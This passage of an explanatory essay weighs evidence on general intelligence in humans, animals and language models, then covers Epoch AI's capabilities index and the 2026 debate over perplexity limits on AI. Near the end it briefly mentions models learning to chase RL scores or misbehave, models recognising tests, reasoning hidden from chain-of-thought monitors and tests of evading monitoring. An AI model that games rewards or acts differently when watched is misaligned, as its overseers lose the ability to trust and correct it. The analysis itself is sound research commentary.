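Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is its speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the level at which it would stop growing without help from other abilities. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps it, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth ends when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability finishes at its own limit plus the help it receives.

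Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew each person's 16 limits independently, so nobody had a built-in general advantage, and set every Mᵢⱼ to 0.05. In the solution to the 16 equations, each ability is proportional to its own limit plus one fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. Because every ability includes that sum, any two of them correlate at 0.51. The simulated correlations were close to 0.5, and a model with a single factor fitted them well.

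The researchers then ran a version with a common cause, in which the limits correlated at 0.5 and the abilities did not help one another. The results looked almost the same, so we cannot tell from a table of test correlations which explanation is correct. Under mutualism, two people may score high for different reasons, one because of an excellent memory and the other because of a gift for language, whereas in the common-cause version both have more of the same thing.

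Evidence of how abilities grow over time can do more to separate these explanations. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* cites findings that a growing vocabulary improves matrix reasoning (finding the rule in a grid of shapes) and that better matrix reasoning improves vocabulary. The psychologist Gilles Gignac argued against mutualism that it should make the general factor strengthen through childhood, whereas he found the factor stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan dispute that mutualism implies this strengthening. Another objection is that practice at one skill usually does little for unrelated skills. This is compatible with mutualism, which requires only weak help between some of the abilities.

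Kovacs and Conway offer a third explanation, process overlap theory. It resembles Thomson's, but it specifies that the processes many tests share are executive ones, which keep attention on a task and hold off distraction. These processes act as a bottleneck, so someone who keeps losing track of the question will fail verbal and spatial items alike, however good their vocabulary or spatial sense. Someone with good attention is limited mainly by the specific abilities each test requires. This explains why correlations between tests are weaker among able people, and why a person's worst performances predict g better than their best ones do. The idea of a general mental power does not obviously predict the second finding.

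On this theory, g is a result of the correlations and has no causal power. Kovacs and Conway compare it to socioeconomic status, an index that combines income, education and occupation. Nobody has a high income because of their high socioeconomic status. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly compares g to horsepower, which is a meaningful measure of a car but doesn't explain how the car moves. He thinks g combines many things that make a brain efficient, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of its signals.

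The statistician Cosma Shalizi was harsher in a blog essay, *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He argued that when scores all correlate positively with one another, it is trivial that each correlates with some weighted sum of them, and no more profound when the scores come from intelligence tests. He added that psychologists judge new tests partly by their agreement with old ones, which helps keep the correlations positive. The pseudonymous blogger Dalliard replied in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* that Shalizi had misstated several facts and left out the best evidence for g.

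Shalizi's point about test design is the weaker one, because Louis Thurstone in the 1930s and J. P. Guilford after him tried to measure separate abilities, and their tests still produced a general factor. Shalizi's point about causes is harder to answer, because Thomson's model and mutualism both produce a strong g without any general ability causing it.

Genetics does not settle the matter either. Deary and colleagues cite a DNA study of seven tests in which a general genetic factor explained an average of 58% of the genetic variance, with a range of 9% to 95% for individual tests. This is consistent with a single cause but also with mutualism, since a gene that improved one ability would indirectly improve others. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to Kovacs and Conway, suggests that g may be only an index at the biological level but is probably a real trait at the psychological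 level. Deary and colleagues defend the importance of g but agree that nobody knows what causes it.

### What IQ says about other minds

LeCun accepts that IQ roughly works for people because they are fairly uniform. But he added on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it measures only one type of ability, which is relevant to some tasks and not others, and that it is meaningless for entities that find quite different things easy.

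LeCun underrates IQ among humans. A good IQ test covers many types of ability, and the total score predicts a wide range of outcomes because those abilities correlate. The similarity between people can't explain these correlations by itself, because if people were exactly alike, they would all get the same scores and there would be nothing to correlate.

Uniformity makes a score mean much the same thing for everyone. A person who can repeat a long string of digits backwards probably has good control of attention, which helps with many other tasks. A cheap phone can store millions of digits and reverse them instantly, but this shows only that it can store and retrieve data, not how well it reasons.

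LeCun is therefore right that IQ does not apply to other kinds of mind. An IQ of 130 puts someone two standard deviations above the average person, and there is no such thing as the IQ of a crow. Pinker's comparison of g to horsepower makes g seem more widely applicable than it is, because horsepower is a unit that an engineer can use to compare a tractor with a sports car, while g only places individuals relative to others in the same population.

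Correlations between human abilities are not evidence either way about whether abilities are related across different kinds of mind. To find out, researchers have to test many kinds of mind and see whether those that do well at one thing also do well at others.

### Animals without a ladder

Psychologists long compared species as if they stood on a ladder, with fish near the bottom, then rats, cats and monkeys, and humans at the top. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized this habit in *Scala Naturae* (1969), named after the medieval "ladder of nature". They pointed out that evolution is a branching tree, and that monkeys did not descend from cats, or cats from rats. The ancestors of living fish have been evolving for just as long as ours, so a living fish is not an early form of mammal. A series of living species therefore cannot show how intelligence evolved from one stage to the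 next.

Their argument removes one reason to expect a single ranking of species, but a ranking could still exist, because unrelated branches could differ consistently in what they can learn and solve. There are two patterns to check for, and either could exist without the other. Individuals of one species that do well on one task may tend to do well on others, as people do, and the averages of different species may show the same pattern.

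In *Individual Differences in the Expression of a "General" Learning Ability in Mice* (2003), Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 genetically diverse mice on five learning tasks. They chose tasks that made different demands on the senses, movement and motivation, including learning to fear a signal, telling odours apart and finding the way in a pool of water. Performance correlated positively across all five tasks, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variance.

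The figure of 38% is close to the human one, but the first component would account for 20% of the variance even if the five tasks were unrelated. If all five correlated equally, a figure of 38% would mean correlations of only about 0.23. Mice that explored more also learned better, so boldness or calm may explain part of what the tasks had in common.

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the field in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017). They concluded that the studies were consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but that researchers still had to show that the animals' g factor reflects intelligence, particularly in primates. Small samples are another problem. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* notes that the choice of tasks and the sample's size and homogeneity affect the quality of any factor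 that researchers extract.

Poirier and colleagues used correlations between pairs of cognitive measures instead of factors in *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-Human Animals?* (2020). They collected 555 of these correlations from published studies. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they took as fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals. With five tasks, correlations of that size would still give a first component that explains 35% of the variance, so a factor can easily make a weak pattern look strong.

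The true correlations may be higher, for the reason Spearman gave. An animal's score on a single test depends heavily on whether it is hungry, frightened or distracted that day. If two runs of the same test correlated at only 0.4, a true correlation of 0.46 between two abilities would appear as 0.185. More reliable tests would show whether this happened. For now, the evidence for a general factor within other species is much weaker than in humans.

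### Comparing species

The evidence across primate species is stronger. In *Do Some Taxa Have Better Domain-General Cognition Than Others?* (2006), Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson combined published laboratory results from nine kinds of experiment, such as reaching around a barrier or learning that the reward had switched to a different choice. The results covered some two dozen genera (groups of closely related species). Some genera did consistently better than others, with the great apes ahead, and there was little sign that particular genera excelled at particular kinds of experiment.

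In *The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence* (2011), Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared 62 primate species by their behaviour outside the laboratory. They counted published reports of five things: inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving companions. They corrected for the fact that scientists watch some species far more than others. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, and one component explained about 65% of the variance. If all five measures were equally correlated, each correlation would be about 0.56, three times the average that Poirier and colleagues found among individual animals.

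Species that scored high on this component also had larger brains and did better in laboratory learning tests. High scores evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. Reports of clever behaviour are an imperfect measure, since observers may look harder for it in animals they already think clever. But the scores match the laboratory results, so observers' expectations are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

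Among primates, a species that is good at one of these things is usually good at the others, so a single ranking captures much, but not all, of how the species differ. This counts against LeCun's claim that nobody can compare minds that find different things easy. But primates are a favourable case for a single ranking, because they have similar eyes, hands and brains. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, hides tens of thousands of seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later. Nobody could predict that from the bird's position on a primate scale. The more two minds differ in their bodies and ways of life, the less we can learn about them from the primate results.

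In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
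|---|---|---|
| Children aged 2½ | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 33% |

The toddlers tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but scored twice as high on the social ones. If intelligence were a single quantity, their lead should have been similar in both areas. Some of the gap on the social tasks may come from the method, because a human demonstrated those tasks to toddlers and apes alike. The orangutans averaged lower than the toddlers in both areas. This does not support LeCun's statement that orangutans are smarter than humans in many domains, though the tasks did not test skills such as finding food across miles of forest.

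In *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* (2010), Herrmann and colleagues analysed how individuals' scores on 15 of these tasks correlated. They found two factors among the chimpanzees and three among the children, but no general factor in either group. Chimpanzees are about as uniform in build as people are, so this is another sign that uniformity does not guarantee a general factor. But the children did not show one either, which suggests that the tasks or the children's age affected the result.

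Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University, is the best-known case of an ape outdoing people. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa described his performance in *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees* (2007). Five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen, white squares then covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, he and university students were both right about 80% of the time. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around the screen, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed at about 80%.

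Ayumu had practised far more than the students had. *Memory for the Order of Briefly Presented Numerals in Humans as a Function of Practice* (2009), by Alan Silberberg and David Kearns, reports that two people reached Ayumu's level of accuracy after training on the task. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported a similar result the following year. Matsuzawa had suggested that our ancestors gave up this kind of memory in exchange for language. If he were right, chimpanzees would be better than humans at this kind of memory and worse at language, even though people who are better at one tend to be better at the other. But the trained people matched Ayumu, so there is little evidence for his suggestion.

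## Whether AI systems line up on one axis

Testing a few hundred apes takes years, but AI developers run each new model on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. They publish many of the results, so researchers can easily check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. Among LLMs, this is mostly true, and the pattern is stronger than it is in people.

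### A general factor in language models

The first studies disagreed. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the results of 29 LLMs on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which re-examines this work, reports that comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance the tasks shared and correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. Given these correlations, a general factor could still sit above all three, as g sits above the broader abilities in Carroll's scheme.

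Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed a much larger sample of 591 models, using 12 tests. Every test loaded heavily on one factor. The average loading was 0.81, so the factor accounted for about 66% of the variance (0.81² = 0.656). They called it artificial general ability, but left open whether it reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. The number of adjustable parameters in a model explained only about 25% of the differences in this factor.

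In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto tried to predict what larger models would be able to do. They ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 77 open models on eight benchmarks. The first component explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

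Later studies also found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers 19. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares ten models on cybersecurity tasks only. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used the widest range of tests in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025).

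| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | about 80% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39 | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% |

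In human studies, the general component usually explains around 40% of the variance in scores. The two highest figures in the table come from the studies with the fewest models, and one of those used only five tests. With five tests, the first component would explain 20% even if the tests were unrelated. But small samples can't account for the whole pattern. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in pairs and found a median correlation of 0.73 between their model rankings. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as mathematics or coding, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different fields.

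There are exceptions, such as the correlation of only 0.04 that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports between a test of writing short programs and a test of difficult general knowledge.

### How Epoch AI puts models on one scale

Epoch AI uses these correlations to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No model has taken every test, and recent models mostly take harder tests than old ones did, so averaging the scores would be unfair. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a solution based on item response theory, with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of test items. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

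1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual data, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

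The formula allows comparisons between models that have no test in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. Its capability is then 10 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the second's, so the second benchmark is 20 points harder. If a second model scores 50% on the first benchmark and a third model scores 50% on the second, the third model is 20 points more capable than the second model.

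Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Its *Included benchmarks* reports 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and takes each model's best result across different settings. It then computes which combinations of values would make the observed scores likely, without using any information about a model's age, maker or computing power. Finally, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale.

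Equal steps on the index represent equal increases in capability only if its formula is right. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. The index's zero point is also arbitrary, so a score of 180 does not mean a model is 20% more capable than one that scores 150.

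The formula also gives each model only one capability value, so it would produce a ranking even if models had quite different strengths. The evidence for a single axis is how well that ranking predicts the scores. Epoch AI found a very good match, which it could not have found if the benchmarks had been mostly unrelated.

### A second component called Claudiness

In its principal component analysis, Epoch AI also found a weaker second component, which it named "Claudiness". This component was only slightly larger than expected from random data. Relative to their general level, models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, while models that scored low were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring all came from OpenAI.

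Later results support the pattern. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to score a model in one field by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimating the model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that most generations of Claude did better in software than their general score predicted, and worse in mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their general scores.

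The post on Claudiness offers two explanations for why a single dimension dominates. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all, so the scores still rise together. Psychologists likewise have difficulty telling whether g, the general factor in human test scores, reflects one underlying ability or several separate ones.

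Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and for several generations its models improved less in mathematics than a single underlying ability would imply. But Claudiness is a weak component, and a developer could improve a few skills with specialised training even in the deep world. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training, though it admits that nobody outside the AI companies knows which tasks those are.

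In a contingent world, LeCun is right that progress consists of many separate advances, even though the scores look like one quantity going up. Developers would have to work on each ability separately, and the ones they neglected would lag behind.

### Why the first factor can mislead

The samples mix old and new models, and newer ones usually have more computing power, better data and better training methods, which improve many abilities at once. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the model's generation and one that varies independently from test to test. If the first part has three times the variance of the second, any two tests will have a correlation of 0.75, close to the 0.73 that Epoch AI found. Among models of the same generation, however, the tests would not correlate.

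Among children aged 4 to 16, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size all correlate because they all increase with age. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people with others of the same age, but Epoch AI's correlations have no such correction, a limitation Epoch AI itself warns about. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that many years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The shared trend can still show whether AI in general is improving, but it is much less useful for deciding which of two current models is better at a particular job.

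The models are also similar because developers train on much of the same text, use similar methods and copy what works for others. Many open models on public leaderboards are further-trained versions of a few base models, so a study of 591 models has far fewer than 591 independent examples. If one widely copied method improves both coding and mathematics, scores on the two will correlate across the sample, even if they would not correlate in AI systems built another way.

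Including several similar tests also strengthens the first component. Suppose AI has just two unrelated abilities, and a researcher uses nine tests of the first and one of the second. If the nine tests correlate at 0.9 with one another, the first component explains (1 + 8 × 0.9)/10 = 82% of the variance, although it has nothing to do with the second ability. The 95% figure for cybersecurity comes from 23 tasks in a single field, so it is weak evidence about intelligence in general. *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for rating what tests demand of AI models, attributes the disagreement between the studies of 2023 partly to a lack of variety in the tests. It adds that psychologists needed decades to assemble a good set for people.

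Even tests of the same skill can differ in how well one dimension summarizes their results. *BenchScope* (2026) applies component analysis to the individual problems within a benchmark. The first component explains 50.5% of the variance in SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, but only 16.5% in BigCodeBench, a collection of varied programming tasks. The third and later components changed depending on which models were included.

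The biggest limitation is the choice of systems in the sample. None of Epoch AI's 59 benchmarks requires a robot to pick something up or a car to cross a busy junction. Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four scores, so a program that only plays chess cannot enter the index, although chess puzzles are one of the benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. If researchers added chess programs, protein-folding systems and driverless cars, and counted every task a system could not attempt as a failure, the correlations would be much weaker. LeCun pointed to cars and robots when he replied to Elon Musk about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so correlations among LLMs can't rebut his argument.

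People do not fit on the scale either. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. Many LLMs have shown the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's formula gives each test taker one capability number, and whoever has the higher number should do better on both tests. The formula therefore cannot account for a person doing better on the puzzles while an LLM does better on the science questions.

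Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring how machines think. She calls AI an "alien intelligence" and recommends borrowing methods from the study of babies and animals. A test that works well for adult humans, such as repeating digits backwards, may measure something else in a machine.

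Like the primates in the previous section, LLMs are similar enough in construction that one ranking captures most of the differences between them. LeCun is right that this ranking does not extend to every kind of mind, but he goes too far if he means that nobody can say whether one LLM is more capable than another.

### The uneven profile

A system's rank among LLMs doesn't show how its abilities compare with a person's. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues addressed this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the theory that grew out of Carroll's survey and made each worth up to 10 percentage points. A system that matched the adult in all ten would score 100%.

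| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 here because it is at least as good in all ten areas and better in seven. But neither model dominates the adult or comes close, because both score zero for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5's total of 57% does not show this zero. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both models zero overall, even though GPT-5 is clearly better.

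The totals also depend on weighting every ability equally. And because 10 is the maximum, a model gets no credit for being far better than the adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so the scale can't measure the progress made in 2026, when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved other famous problems. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-5, and its scores describe the shape of the profile in 2025, not the current level.

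Recent results on paid work are similarly uneven. For the Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and had human evaluators judge whether each result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

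In the same month that an AI model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the AI system with the best result on ordinary freelance work still failed nearly three out of five projects. This supports LeCun's point that a system's best achievement can be a poor guide to its other abilities.

The 41.3% score comes from comparing the model's work on each project with that of a professional in that trade, not with one person's work on all of them. Hardly any architect could also produce a good animation, and most people working alone would probably score far below 41.3%. So the model is worse than the specialists taken together, but may well be better than any one of them across the whole set. This particular weakness is also shrinking quickly, given the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

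The freelance results also give a rough test of the single score. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, lists scores of 179.4 for Fable 5.2 and 177.4 for Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Under Epoch AI's formula, a two-point lead could raise the success rate from 21% to 41.3% only if the Remote Labor Index had a slope of about 0.49, more than twice that of ARC-AGI. With a slope of 0.21, the lead would have to be nearly five points. Either this benchmark separates models unusually sharply, or Fable 5.2 has a particular strength in freelance work that its general score does not capture. Some of the gap may also come from different test settings.

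### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Any such limit requires a way to measure a model's capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

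To calculate perplexity, a tester runs the model on a text that was not in its training data and records the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 1/64 is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

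Researchers usually use the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. In the example, it is ln 4, or about 1.39. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's log-perplexity figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later OpenAI model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and that model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds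 that OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code.

Pachocki argues from a view of AI close to the deep world. He thinks most of the techniques developers use only harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, learning to compress a huge body of data. A good predictor can store text in less space, so prediction and compression are equivalent. Perplexity is also practical because it doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before a model starts RL. Pachocki wanted "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

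Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's figures, but named three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 机器之心 describes these drawbacks in detail.

Loss leaves out whatever a model learns from RL. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

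| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was far more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so someone who watched only loss would have missed most of what happened in AI during those years.

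Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change how training ends, or train the model partly for something other than predicting the next token, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. By contrast, a company could lower its score on a capabilities index only by selling a worse product or lying.

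*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) had already given the extreme example that a developer could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite.

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more RL on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in how one gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. He compared four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together, as evidence that stronger pretraining can help. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. He called this evidence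 preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at recognising that it was being tested.

### Replies and alternatives

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not correspond directly to particular tasks, that reasoning step by step improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity. There is also a safety argument for limiting pretraining. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before answering, and OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Kaplan accepts this finding but replies that the models that do the monitoring will improve too, and he still thinks unrestricted RL is the greater risk.

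Larsen and colleagues, who published two days before Kaplan, support a perplexity limit even though they expect developers to make progress despite it. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They think this makes the limit incomplete but not harmful, and that companies could add other limits later. They also want outside auditors to check training methods and data for tricks. Their answer meets the first two objections if the auditors are competent, but it does less to meet the third, Kaplan's worry that the limit itself would change how companies train.

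Losses are also hard to compare across companies. Anthropic reports losses of 0.24 to 0.31 and OpenAI 0.76 to 0.99, but they use different test texts, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 1.0, and another splits it into 200 tokens, with an average loss of 1.2. The second model predicted the text better despite its higher average loss, because its total loss is 240 rather than 250. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens, thezvi reports. Microsoft could compare one of its models directly with OpenAI's, at 0.819, because it used the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test text.

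Even if perplexity scores were perfectly comparable, we could not tell from them what a model can do. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki extrapolated his range of 0.68 to 0.70 from a few models. thezvi doubts that the jump in mathematics shows much about perplexity in particular, since everything else was improving at the same time.

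METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the relationship between loss and the capabilities index is also unstable. OpenAI's loss has been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but the index has not sped up as much.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the capabilities index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work of building new models and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as performance.

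The capabilities index is also a single number, so Kaplan does not share LeCun's objection to ranking AI models. His examples show only that two reasonable rankings of the same models can disagree, and that a limit based on one of them could stop the wrong model. Several separate limits would avoid the need for an overall ranking, because a developer would have to stop when a model crossed any of them. Nobody would have to decide how much mathematical ability equals a given ability to evade monitoring.

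## How much of the space of possible problems any system can cover

People chose all the tasks in the tests described so far because they found them useful, difficult or interesting. LeCun's second claim is that any system can handle only a tiny part of the whole problem space, most of which nobody would ever think of testing. He supports this by counting possible tasks and by citing the no free lunch theorems. The mathematics is correct in both cases, but the same limits apply to every machine that anyone could build, so they give little reason to doubt that a machine could greatly surpass people.

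### Counting yes-or-no rules

LeCun uses vision as his example. For simplicity, he assumes that each of the roughly one million nerve fibres from an eye is either on or off. Deciding whether a cat is in view then means applying a Boolean function, a rule that assigns yes or no to every possible pattern of on and off fibres. He asks how many such functions exist and how many of them a brain could compute.

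Each additional input doubles the number of patterns, so n inputs have 2^n patterns. A rule gives one of two answers for each pattern, so there are 2^(2^n) rules. With a single input there are four rules: always yes, always no, yes only when the input is on, and yes only when it is off.

| Inputs | Patterns | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
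| 7 | 128 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

If ten billion people each named a new rule every second for ten billion years, they would name about 3 × 10²⁷ rules, a negligible share of those possible for seven inputs. A million fibres allow 2^1,000,000 patterns and 2^(2^1,000,000) rules. The 2019 transcript from AI Podcast Clips incorrectly gives the first figure as the number of rules.

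In a reply to Hassabis on X in December 2025, LeCun estimated how many bits it would take to describe the brain. He assumed 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and 32 bits for each one, which gives 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. There can therefore be at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains. Even if each of them computed a different rule, together they would cover only about one rule in 2^(10^301,030).

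This count includes every brain a person could have after any upbringing or training. LeCun therefore means that most of the rules are impossible for people to learn, whatever their education. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same comparison when they write that people can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of the possible functions.

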